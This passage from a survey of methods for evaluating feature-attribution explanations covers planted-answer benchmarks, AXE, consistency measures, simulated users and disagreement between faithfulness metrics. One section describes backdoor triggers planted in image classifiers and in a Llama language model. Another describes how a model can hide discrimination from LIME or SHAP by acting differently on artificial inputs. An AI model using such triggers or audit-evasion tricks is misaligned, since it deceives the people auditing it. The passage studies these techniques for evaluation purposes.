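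If a part depends on several features, the test compares the sum of the explanation's scores for those features with the part's true contribution. In the original spam filter, the two words together contribute 0.6. Shapley values of 0.3 and 0.3 would pass, as would scores of 0.6 and 0, but the single-removal scores of 0 and 0 would fail. The test doesn't check how a method divides credit among interacting features, although this can decide the ranking.

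SHAP had the lowest error on every real dataset, measured by cosine distance, which is 0 when the explanation's scores are in the right proportions. SHAP's error was at most 0.003 on tabular data and 0.049 on images of digits, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. On the generated formulas, every method got worse as the number of features and interactions grew.

However, the comparison favours SHAP. In an additive model, exact Shapley values give each part its value minus its average. Carmichael and Scheirer add the true average back before comparing, so exact Shapley values equal the true contributions. For LIME, they multiply each coefficient by the feature's value. If a part is x² and x is 3, the true contribution is 9. A straight line fitted very close to that point has a slope of 6, so the comparison credits LIME with 18. The slope is correct, but it measures how fast the part changes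 near that point, not how much the part contributes.

SHAP's errors on complicated formulas probably come from shortcuts in estimating Shapley values, because the exact values for the features in a part always add up to the right total, even when the features interact.

Carmichael and Scheirer also object to the common shortcut of using a linear model's coefficients as the answer key. SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the feature's difference from the baseline, so a correct SHAP explanation can score badly against this key. The developers of AXE, a later evaluation method, object to comparing explanations with ideal ones at all.

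Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, took this approach further by setting the internal weights of small neural networks by hand. Each network does one thing that might confuse an explanation method. In one, some features cancel others, much as a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug cancels the reassurance of a normal temperature. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data. These were the mean squared errors on the cancelling features, where lower is better:

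| Method | Hand-built network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.253 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 |

Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP estimate the same quantity, so the large gap between them again points to estimation error. Integrated gradients did much worse on the hand-built network than on the trained one. In the hand-built network, a cancelled signal and its gradient both become exactly zero, so neither feature gets credit. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, leaving a nonzero gradient.

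A known answer can also reveal a bug in the software. On a network with irrelevant features, the DeepLIFT implementation in Captum, a popular software library, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a step that the library applied in the wrong place, and fixing it reduced the error to zero. Without a known answer, a user might have blamed the model or the method instead of the code.

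### Leaving the model no alternative

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) sought to establish only which of two models relies more on a feature. Their benchmark, BAM, has 100,000 images made by pasting objects such as dogs into scenes such as bamboo forests. They trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object classifier's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about chance, while the scene classifier's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. A faithful method should therefore assign more importance to the dog in the object classifier than in the scene classifier.

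BAM has three scores. Model contrast is the object's average attribution in the object classifier minus its average attribution in the scene classifier. The input dependence rate is the share of images in which a pasted object gets less attribution in the scene classifier than the scenery it covers. For the input independence rate, Yang and Kim add a dog adjusted to barely change the model's output, and count how often the attribution of that region changes by less than 10%.

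Grad-CAM did well on all three scores. Plain gradients did well on the two input scores but had low model contrast, so the best choice depends partly on the score. Most of the other methods gave the useless dog much more credit in over 80% of images, which would lead a user to think the dog mattered.

In another part of BAM, dogs appear in every training image of some scenes, such as bamboo forests, and in no images of other scenes. Yang and Kim expected the classifier to use the dog as a clue. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that the classifier could ignore the dog and recognise the forest. Yang and Kim had checked whether it used the dog by removing the dog from the images, which lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. But this classifier had never seen a bamboo forest without a dog, so accuracy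 may have fallen partly because the images were unfamiliar. This is the usual problem with removal tests, and the planted answer here depends on one.

Zhou and colleagues forced a model to use the planted feature. They assigned labels at random to photographs of two bird species, so that nothing in the original photographs could predict the labels. They then altered one part of every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark. A model that labels new images correctly more than 95% of the time must be using the alteration, because without it the model could only guess.

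They measured the share of attribution that fell inside the altered region, which should be close to 100% whichever pixels in the region the model uses. When different alterations marked different labels, they counted every region where an alteration could appear, since the absence of an alteration is also evidence about the label.

They trained 100 models with five types of alteration and evaluated the 70 or so that passed 95% accuracy. SHAP did best of five methods, but on average it put only 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image. A random map would have put 40% there. The methods often found a watermark more easily than the absence of one, so an explanation of a negative prediction could be especially misleading.

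Zhou and colleagues got an even clearer result from a similar experiment on text. They randomly labelled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The model reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using these articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the model's attention weight, or 10.3% on average over 11 training runs, so attention weights were almost useless as a guide to what the model relied on.

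### Hidden triggers

A trigger is a planted feature that makes a model give an unexpected answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, trained image classifiers to respond to several triggers. When test images contained a smiley emoji, for example, the classifiers labeled 95.8% of them "bullfrog". They ran 16 explanation methods on images containing a trigger, and measured the correlation between each method's map and the trigger's location.

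They also scored a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier. Only occlusion consistently beat it. Plain gradients, LIME, Shapley value sampling and two other methods that alter the input did modestly better on average.

The score is harsher than recall. During training, a trigger covered a 64-by-64-pixel square of a 224-by-224 image. If the classifier recognises the smiley from one quarter of that square, and a method highlights exactly that quarter, the correlation is only 0.48, although the explanation is perfect. Occlusion covers whole blocks of an image, so its maps may fit a square trigger better than scattered pixels do. That could explain some of its lead, but not why some methods scored below an edge detector.

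Later work also uses triggers. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) list criteria for a reliable benchmark and warn that results also depend on how researchers process the maps and which output they explain. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trace predictions to regions of particular training images and report that this reveals patch-based shortcuts that conventional attribution methods miss.

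Lee and colleagues trained the language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to reply with one fixed token and nothing else when a trigger word appears in the prompt. They trained two versions, one of which follows the rule more reliably but is worse at other tasks. The table shows the share of attribution that fell on the trigger word. This share can be negative because individual attributions can be positive or negative.

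| Method | Less reliable version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The absolute scores collapsed on the less reliable version, but the order of the methods stayed the same, which supports Sippy and colleagues' advice to use such scores only for comparisons. The evidence for that order is weaker there, because the gaps between methods were small compared with the variation in each method's scores. A single trigger word also suits removal, as the two-word rule in Data Staining does, because the model needs that word and deleting it undoes the behaviour.

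### Did the model learn the planted rule?

If the model learned a different rule from the planted one, a faithful explanation will disagree with the planted answer. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on images of dogs and birds that always appeared against particular backgrounds, and claimed that a correct explanation should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same images and found that it was highly accurate when shown either the background or the animal alone, so an explanation that highlighted the dog could well have been right.

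Data Staining has this kind of gap because its 90% check covers only reviews that contain both planted words. A model that changes the label whenever the first word appears would pass, but a correct explanation of that model would include only the first word. The model would mislabel reviews that contain only the first word, but if that word is rare, these mistakes would hardly affect overall accuracy. Testing reviews that contain only one of the words would reveal them.

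Sippy and colleagues had some direct evidence that their logistic regression and decision tree models learned the intended rule. These models can be read, and in every run the planted words were the most important ones in them. The black-box models, trained on the same data, may have learned the same rule, but nobody could check this by reading them. Zhou and colleagues' random labels give a stronger guarantee for black boxes, but they leave the model nothing else to learn.

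The 2026 synthetic framework avoids the problem by taking its answers from the trained model. It builds on FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds made from parts such as beaks and wings. Training includes birds with missing parts, so removing a part doesn't create an unfamiliar kind of input. The framework removes one part at a time and treats the change in the model's score as the true importance of that part. This doesn't require the model to be accurate or to have learned any particular rule. One of the classifiers, which works on outlines of birds converted to time series, had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of only 0.63.

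For tabular data, the framework lowers one feature at a time by a hundredth of its range, so the answers it treats as correct are close to gradients. SHAP and integrated gradients could therefore score badly even when they correctly measure what they are designed to measure, as in Bilodeau and colleagues' tests of small changes. The framework's tests of nine common methods found significant limitations, some of which may come from this difference in what is being measured.

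### From planted rules to natural behaviour

Even when a model has definitely learned the planted rule, a method that finds the rule may not find the reasons behind the model's ordinary predictions. Casper and colleagues note that implanting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the model's response, so real faults may be much harder to find.

Yang and Kim accept that BAM doesn't guarantee anything about natural images. They consider it an easier test, so a method that fails it will probably fail harder ones too. This is reasonable for BAM's photographs, but an artificial model isn't always easier to explain. Integrated gradients had almost three times as much error on the hand-built network with cancelling features as on the trained one. Anyone who wanted to explain the trained network would have been wrong to reject the method because of its error on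 the hand-built one.

Comparisons between methods may not carry over to natural text either. Removal did well in Data Staining and on the trigger word, where the behaviour stopped as soon as a planted word was missing. In natural text, several words may each be enough for the prediction, as in the original spam filter, and removing them one at a time would then miss them all. None of the tests where removal did best included this situation, so they are weak evidence that it would do best on ordinary reviews.

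A planted feature is more useful when it resembles the behaviour we are worried about. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which developers first train models that are certain to use a known feature and check whether their explanation methods highlight it. A hospital that suspects its X-ray classifier relies on watermarks could train a similar classifier to rely on a watermark, then choose a method that highlights the watermark. Researchers have also used models with planted rules in experiments on people, to control whether the explanation people see is correct.

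A dry run is less useful for faults that nobody suspects. When Zhou and colleagues varied how visible their alterations were, SHAP found watermarks more easily as the text got larger, and no method was reliable on the faint ones. People can often spot a large watermark in the images themselves, so they need the most help with small ones.

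## What an explanation lets a program predict

Researchers can plant answers only in models they build for the purpose. For an ordinary model, they can test whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's outputs. A program can take the person's place, which makes the test less expensive and easier to repeat. But as Subhash and colleagues point out, a list of attributions doesn't by itself provide a way to predict an output. Researchers have to add a procedure that turns the list into a prediction, and that procedure also affects the result.

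### AXE

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose a test called AXE for models that classify rows of a table. They start from three principles for scoring local explanations:

- **Local contextualization:** the score should not always favour the same explanation for different inputs.
- **Model relativism:** the score should not always favour the same explanation for different models.
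- **On-manifold evaluation:** the score should depend only on how the model treats realistic inputs.

Some benchmarks use a linear model's coefficients as the answer key for every input, which violates local contextualization. Rawal and colleagues add that measures of agreement with such a key are coarse. If the coefficients are 0.7 and 0.3, any explanation with two positive scores in the right order gets full marks, just as it would if the coefficients were 0.99 and 0.01. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to AXE, which uses only the order of the features. The complaint about local contextualization doesn't apply to answer keys worked out separately for each input, such as Carmichael and Scheirer's true contributions.

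Removal and noise tests violate the requirement of on-manifold evaluation because they feed the model artificial inputs. Rawal and colleagues also argue that the way inputs are altered favours particular explanation methods, as Yeh and colleagues had proved for the infidelity measure.

AXE alters nothing. It scores a ranking in three steps:

1. Keep only the top n features of the input.
2. Find the k rows in the dataset that are most similar to the input on those features.
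3. Use the model's outputs for those rows to predict its output for this input.

The AXE score is the share of inputs for which the prediction is right. To test the whole ranking, we can compute the score for every n and take the area under the curve of score against n.

Suppose a spam filter blocks every message that contains "free" and ignores everything else. Of 100 messages, 50 contain "free". "Winner" appears in 45 of those 50 and in 5 of the others. Half of the messages with "free" and half of those without it come from unknown senders. We set n to 1 and let all the messages that match on the top feature vote.

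If the ranking puts "free" first, the vote is always right and the score is 1. If it puts "winner" first, the vote is right for 90 messages and the score is 0.9. If it puts the sender first, the vote is tied and the score is 0.5. AXE orders the three rankings sensibly, although 0.9 is a high score for a ranking that starts with a word the filter doesn't use.

Rawal and colleagues compared AXE with eight older measures on four datasets, using explanations from seven sources, one of which produced random scores. AXE's results were broadly similar with 1, 3, 5 or 9 neighbours. None of the older measures reliably separated the random scores from the real methods, and the prediction gap measures ranked the random scores particularly well. A toy example suggests one reason. If a model checks only whether one feature is above zero, small amounts of noise never change its output, so the prediction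 gap is zero for every ranking.

### Catching explanations that hide discrimination

Slack and colleagues showed in 2019 how a company could hide discrimination from LIME or SHAP. Both methods run the model on artificial inputs. The company could build a model that uses race or gender on realistic inputs but a harmless feature on artificial ones, so the explanation lists the harmless feature.

Rawal and colleagues recreated ten such models on three datasets about lending and crime. For each model, they wrote by hand a correct explanation, which put the protected feature first, and a false one, which put a harmless decoy first. AXE rated the correct explanation better for all ten models, with scores of 0.955 to 1.000 against 0.680 to 0.765 for the false one. The prediction gap on important features rated it better for seven models, and a companion measure, which adds noise to the unimportant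 features, did so for only three.

This was an easy case for AXE. On realistic inputs, each model based its decisions on a single feature, so that feature necessarily predicted the output almost perfectly. The experiment can't show what AXE does when a model uses one feature but another best predicts its output.

### Features that predict but are not used

If "winner" accompanied "free" in every message, ranking "winner" first would also score 1, even though the filter doesn't use that word. Likewise, if a lender's model used only postcodes, and postcodes were closely correlated with race, AXE would give a high score to an explanation that named race.

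Rawal and colleagues don't address this objection, but their definition implies a reply. They call an explanation good if it identifies the features that best predict the model's outputs, and they cite user studies that suggest people find such explanations useful. "Winner" meets that definition. Someone who only wants to guess which messages the filter will block could use either word, but the choice matters to a spammer deciding which word to delete to get past the filter.

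To find out which of two inseparable words the filter uses, we have to show it a message with only one of them. On-manifold evaluation excludes such messages if they don't occur in the data. This keeps unfamiliar inputs from affecting AXE, but it also rules out the test we need.

The same limit applies to the follow-up by Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well, and they argue that good explanations should help people choose among them by showing how they differ. Their evidence comes from the same ten models as before. AXE can distinguish models that give different outputs on the data. But if two models give the same output for every row, AXE must give any ranking the same score for both, even if one model uses race and the other uses postcodes.

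Another weakness of AXE is that it can give a high score to irrelevant features, because an explanation method may choose different features for each input. Suppose a filter blocks half of all messages, and ten irrelevant features are each slightly more common in blocked messages by chance. Each feature alone predicts the filter's decision correctly for only about half of the messages. But a method with access to that decision can pick a feature for each message that happens to predict it correctly. If the features are independent, all ten are wrong for only about one message in 1,024, so the method scores about 0.999 without naming any feature the filter uses.

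*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that when a system trains one model to select features and another to predict from the selection, the selector can encode the answer in its choice of features. If there are at least as many features as classes, selecting a single feature is enough to convey the answer, whatever that feature's value.

### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, ask whether inputs that share an explanation also share a prediction. If e(x) is the explanation of input x, and x′ is another input drawn from the data on which people will use the model, they define

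$$\text{Consistency}(x)=\Pr\bigl[f(x')=f(x)\;\big|\;e(x')=e(x)\bigr],$$

$$\text{Sufficiency}(x)=\Pr\bigl[f(x')=f(x)\;\big|\;e(x)\text{ applies to }x'\bigr].$$

This sufficiency measure gives the model unaltered inputs, whereas DeYoung and colleagues' measure of the same name gives it only the selected words.

Suppose ten messages contain "hello". A spam filter lets eight through with the explanation "contains hello" and blocks the other two with the explanation "contains free". Every message explained by "contains hello" gets through, so the consistency of that explanation is 1. But the explanation is also true of the two blocked messages, so its sufficiency is only 0.8.

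Sufficiency requires a clear rule for when an explanation applies to another input. A highlighted word has such a rule, but a list of LIME or SHAP scores doesn't, so Dasgupta and colleagues consider only consistency for those methods.

To estimate either property, they take a sample of n inputs. For each input x<sub>i</sub>, they count the inputs in the sample that share its explanation (or to which its explanation applies), N<sub>i</sub>, and how many of those have the same prediction, M<sub>i</sub>. Both counts include x<sub>i</sub> itself. The estimate is

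$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,N_i>1}\frac{M_i-1}{N_i-1}.$$

An explanation that matches no other input adds nothing to the sum, so the estimate is too low when explanations rarely repeat. Dasgupta and colleagues show that an accurate estimate needs a sample roughly in proportion to the number of possible explanations. In one test, they used each decision tree to explain its own predictions, so the true value was 1. For a tree with 2,048 possible explanations, the estimate took 4,300 samples to reach 0.9. They also prove that if every explanation is different, no finite sample can distinguish a method with a consistency of 1 from one with a consistency of 0.5.

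Estimating consistency is a serious problem for feature rankings. In theory, SHAP is perfectly consistent, because its scores add up to the output minus a constant, so identical scores imply identical outputs. But on a dataset of people's incomes with 14 features, its estimated consistency was 0.02 because exact scores almost never repeat. Rounding the scores coarsely raised the estimate to 0.95. Keeping only their rank order gave 0.15, which isn't surprising because 14 features can be ordered in about 87 billion ways.

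Even perfect consistency doesn't show that an explanation identifies the right features. If we recorded only the position of the highlighted word, a method that highlights the first word of every blocked message and the second word of every message that wasn't blocked would be perfectly consistent, because each position always goes with the same decision.

The most faithful method can also change with the data. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the income data into two groups with different shares of high earners, a rule-based method called Anchors had the highest consistency in one group (0.934) and SHAP had the highest in the other (0.885). Someone choosing a method by this measure would have to compare the methods again for each population.

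### Programs in place of study participants

User studies are expensive, so most compare only a few explanation methods. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) propose screening methods with simulated evaluations, or SimEvals, before running a user study. Each SimEval trains a machine-learning model on the information a participant would see, paired with the right answers, and measures the model's accuracy on new examples.

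They tried this on three tasks: predicting a model's output (forward simulation), judging whether the output would rise if a particular feature increased, and detecting a fault in the model's training data, where missing ages had been filled in with the average age. They compared the program with people from an earlier study for forward simulation, and recruited 20 people per condition for each of the other two tasks. GAM in the table is a generalized additive model, whose parts people can read directly.

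| Task | Information shown | Program's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Would the output rise? | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Was the data faulty? | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
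| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Outputs only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The program's figures come from 16 training examples for forward simulation and 1,000 for the question about a rising output. For the faulty data, each example contained 1,000 data points.

The large gaps for the program matched large gaps for people in the two new studies. The smaller gaps are less informative. On the question about a rising output, the program did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse, and neither difference was clear. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to rely only on statistically significant gaps and not to use the program's accuracy to forecast people's accuracy.

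LIME was the best choice for judging whether the output would rise but the worst of the three explanation methods for detecting faulty data. SHAP did poorly at judging whether the output would rise, as we would expect from Bilodeau and colleagues' work on small changes, but well at detecting faulty data. No one could have predicted both results from a single faithfulness score for each method.

A later study, *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), applied SimEvals to fraud detection and found general agreement with an earlier user study, which found no statistically significant difference among three explanation methods. This agreement adds little evidence, because both tests used small samples and could easily have missed a real difference. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, concludes that simulation can't yet replace people,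 partly because it leaves out their cognitive biases. Chen and colleagues agree, and intend SimEvals only for deciding which methods to test on people.

In forward simulation, the explanation may also reveal the output the program is supposed to predict. Given 32 training examples and LIME explanations, the program predicted the model's outputs with 99.8% accuracy. LIME fits a linear model to those outputs, so the program may simply have learned to infer the prediction from the scores.

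### Student models

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, avoid this leak by withholding explanations during the test. A student model learns to imitate a teacher model from examples of the teacher's predictions, with the important words marked. It then predicts the teacher's outputs on new texts without marks. The explanation method scores well if its marks make the student more accurate. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) states the underlying assumption that good explanations should teach a student to imitate the teacher better than bad explanations or none.

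The teacher classified film reviews as positive or negative. Pruthi and colleagues compared seven explanation methods, each marking the top 10% of words, and trained four kinds of student. Some students learned to direct their attention to the marked words, and others learned to predict the marks as a second task. The teacher's attention weights usually helped students most, followed by integrated gradients and layer conductance, a related gradient method. The rankings of methods from different students and ways of learning had an average rank correlation of 0.52, so the ranking depends partly on the choice of student.

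They also tested a trick that marks the first 10% of words in positive reviews and the next 10% in negative ones. A program that saw these marks during the test could get every answer right. The marks reduced accuracy from 91.5% to 82.8% for a student with 1,000 examples. But the protection wasn't complete. With 4,000 examples, the trick raised the simplest student's accuracy from 71.1% to 77.4%, close to the 78.1% reached with attention weights, though the trick's gain wasn't statistically significant.

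The success of attention weights is hard to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' experiment, in which the weights barely pointed to the words a model had to be using. The two experiments used different models and texts, so both results may be right. But marks can also score well on the student-teacher test without reflecting the teacher's reasoning. The teacher classified 93.5% of reviews correctly, so marks on words like "dreadfully boring" could teach the student to recognise sentiment and so imitate the teacher better, even if the teacher had relied on other words.

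Pruthi and colleagues then tried the test on 30 people in three groups. Each person saw 40 reviews with the model's predictions and marked words, then guessed the model's predictions for 20 more reviews without marks. Half of the reviews were ones the model had misclassified, so that people couldn't succeed just by judging the sentiment themselves. The table compares their accuracy with that of a student trained on 1,000 examples.

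| Marked words | Student model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 93.9% | 69% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 68% |
| Random | 90.6% | 75% |

People did best with random marks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Ten people per group were too few to rule out a real benefit from attention weights. Still, people's results in this experiment don't support those from the student models.

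### Language models as readers

A language model can read an explanation written in words, so it can stand in for a participant without special training. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave GPT-5-mini a passage, a question about it and another model's answer, with or without an explanation of that answer. GPT-5-mini then predicted the other model's answer to a different question about the same passage. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions and three smaller models.

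Naming the most important sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 9.9 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on the model, while naming the most important words changed it by −1.1 to 0.6 points. Both explanations came from the same attribution method, so using sentences instead of words as features made more difference here than switching methods does in many comparisons.

The models' own step-by-step reasoning helped even more, raising accuracy by 18.4 to 24.0 points. But much of that gain wasn't specific to the model that wrote the reasoning. Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy at predicting Llama's answers by 24.0 points, and its accuracy at predicting the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. The reasoning evidently helped GPT-5-mini mainly by clarifying the passage.

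Hong and Roth also trained student models. For the attribution explanations, the students' results had a weak or negative rank correlation with GPT-5-mini's, so such explanations helped the two simulated users in different cases. How closely either matches real people is still unknown.

In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model answers new questions more accurately when the solved examples in its prompt have more faithful explanations. The explanations were written text rather than feature rankings, and the study did not measure whether the model could predict another model's output. Each prompt contained six solved examples with explanations the model had written itself. The researchers chose the examples either at random or by one of two faithfulness scores, and tested four models on six sets of questions.

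Choosing the most faithful explanations raised average accuracy by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, whichever faithfulness score was used. Choosing the least faithful ones lowered it by about 0.04. Much of this difference comes from one set of maths problems. Without that set, under one of the scores, the least faithful explanations raised accuracy by 0.028 and the most faithful ones by only 0.011.

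The experiment also can't isolate the effect of faithfulness, because choosing a different explanation also changed the question. All the examples were questions the model had originally got wrong. Dhaini and colleagues had it write new explanations for the correct answers, so the explanations didn't describe the reasoning behind its original answers. The two faithfulness scores gave conflicting results for roughly half of the explanations, so which examples counted as "the most faithful" often depended on the score.

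## Do the measures agree?

Different faithfulness measures often favour different explanations, so several groups have tested the measures themselves. Because most models have no known correct explanation to check a measure against, each group chose its own standard for what makes a measure good.

### Consistency from image to image

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, took their checks from psychological testing, where a test must give consistent results before anyone asks whether it measures the right thing. They trained one classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and explained its predictions for 10,000 test images using plain gradients, gradients times input, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the output score backwards through the network. They added an edge detector, which ignores the classifier,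 as a baseline.

The comparison covered three measures. Two were versions of AOPC. One replaces the most relevant pixels first, and the other replaces the least relevant first, so for that version a smaller fall in confidence is better. The third measure, the faithfulness estimate, correlates each pixel's attribution with the fall in confidence when that pixel alone changes.

The two versions of AOPC ranked the methods in opposite orders. Gradients times input and SHAP did best when the most relevant pixels were removed first. When the least relevant were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradients times input came last. An edge map gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and filling those areas with the average colour removes little that a classifier uses.

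SHAP and gradients times input also give some pixels negative scores, so the reversed test begins by removing pixels that count as evidence against the predicted class. That should raise confidence, but the classifier was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or lower, both methods beat a random order.

Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the scores that pairs of measures gave to the same maps. The table shows the range of these correlations across the five sources of maps.

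| Pair of measures | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate and AOPC, most relevant first | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Faithfulness estimate and AOPC, least relevant first | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| AOPC, most relevant first and least relevant first | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| AOPC, most relevant first, with random and average colours | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The third row shows less agreement than it seems to, if these are AOPC scores as the paper defines them. Under that definition, a low score is good when the least relevant pixels are changed first, so a positive correlation means that maps with good scores on one version tend to have bad scores on the other. This is probably because the classifier loses confidence more easily on some images, whichever pixels are changed. Even the two versions of the same measure in the bottom row disagree quite often.

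Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to test whether a measure ranks the methods in the same order on every image. Alpha is 1 for identical orders and 0 for chance agreement. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. When alpha is low, the method with the best average may not be the best for the next image. This doesn't prove that the measure is faulty, because the most faithful method may really differ between a frog and a ship. Tomsett and colleagues tested one model on one task, and they present the results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

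### Telling real explanations from random ones

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example of sharp disagreement between measures. For one sentence from a film review, LIME's explanation was the best of four by one measure and the worst by another. Word omission, which scores each word by deleting it, was worst by the first measure and best by the second.

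They propose judging measures by diagnosticity, the probability that a measure F prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

$$D(F)=P\bigl(u \succ_F v \;\big|\; u \succ v\bigr).$$

Here u ≻ v means that explanation u is more faithful than v, and u ≻<sub>F</sub> v means that F rates it as more faithful. Nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, so Chan and colleagues paired each real explanation with random scores and assumed that the real one was better. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text collections (two of film reviews and one of news) and two models, the language model BERT and a simpler convolutional network. These are the average diagnosticities:

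| Measure | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity (correlation as words return) | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation as words are removed | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of words removed before the decision changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether removing the top word changes the decision | 8.1% | 10.5% |

The last measure has only two possible scores, so the real and random explanations usually tie, and a tie counts as a failure. Its 8.1% is therefore low mainly because of ties, not because random explanations score higher. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also take at most five runs of the model per text, compared with an average of 87 for the two correlation measures.

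The differences among the top three measures are small compared with the uncertainty about which explanations are better. Chan and colleagues prove that if each real explanation has a probability of less than ε of being the less faithful one, the estimate is off by at most ε. An ε of 5% would be enough to account for the differences among the top three.

A more serious limitation is that telling a good method's scores from random ones is easier than ordering two good methods. A measure could have a diagnosticity of 100% and still get every comparison between LIME and integrated gradients wrong. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) randomly masked parts of each word's numerical representation, in proportion to the word's score, instead of removing whole words. This raised the average diagnosticity of comprehensiveness from 0.394 to 0.529, and of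 sufficiency from 0.349 to 0.462, but the measures still disagreed about which explanation methods were best.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, replaced the random scores with explanations that are wrong for a known reason. They studied explanations written in words, so their results may not apply to feature rankings. They edited the facts available to a language model, mainly by stating new ones in its prompt. Suppose the edited facts make Berlin the capital of France in one version of the model and London in another. Both versions answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but an explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful only to the first.

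The study tested seven measures on two models and four tasks. No measure was significantly better than the 0.50 baseline in all eight combinations. The most reliable one rewords the model's step-by-step reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same. It scored between 0.509 and 0.609, but was significantly above 0.50 in only five of the eight combinations. Other measures varied far more. For example, one that replaces the reasoning with dots scored 0.824 on fact-checking for one model and 0.280 for the other.

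Ties explain some of the worst results here too. When the measure that uses dots recorded only whether the answer changed, its score on fact-checking was 0.008 instead of 0.824. The supposedly known answers were also doubtful on one task, about analogies between cities and countries. Zaman and Srivastava found that on this task the edited model gave the faithful explanation a higher probability than the unfaithful one less than half the time. The edits had probably failed, so low scores there may not be due to flaws in the measures.

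### Explanations that should score perfectly

One might expect a good measure to give a perfect explanation a perfect score. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested this with decision trees, whose steps can be read directly. They trained one tree on images of simple shapes on black backgrounds and another on similar images with textured backgrounds. Each explanation listed the pixels that the tree had checked to reach its answer, weighted by how useful each check was for sorting the training images.

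| Measure | Perfect score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| AOPC | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that these measures are too unreliable for real use. But we shouldn't expect a perfect explanation to always score 1, because Edin and colleagues showed that the highest AOPC any ranking can reach depends on the model. The weights are also questionable, because a check that was useful for sorting the training images may have little effect on the output for the image being explained, and infidelity penalises the difference.

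The drop from 0.79 to 0.30 is harder to dismiss because the researchers built the explanations the same way for both trees. They attribute the drop to unfamiliar inputs, since black patches blend into a black background but stand out against a texture.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) made explanations gradually worse so that they didn't need a perfect score. For a logistic regression model, they calculated each feature's contribution as its value times its coefficient, then assigned a growing share of these explanations to the wrong inputs. A good measure should fall steadily as that share grows.

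Of their three measures, only ablation did. It perturbs features in ranked order and tracks the model's accuracy. Bottleneck distance, which compares the overall shapes of two sets of explanations, barely changed until half of the explanations were misplaced. The prediction gap (PGI), which adds noise to the top features, went up and down.

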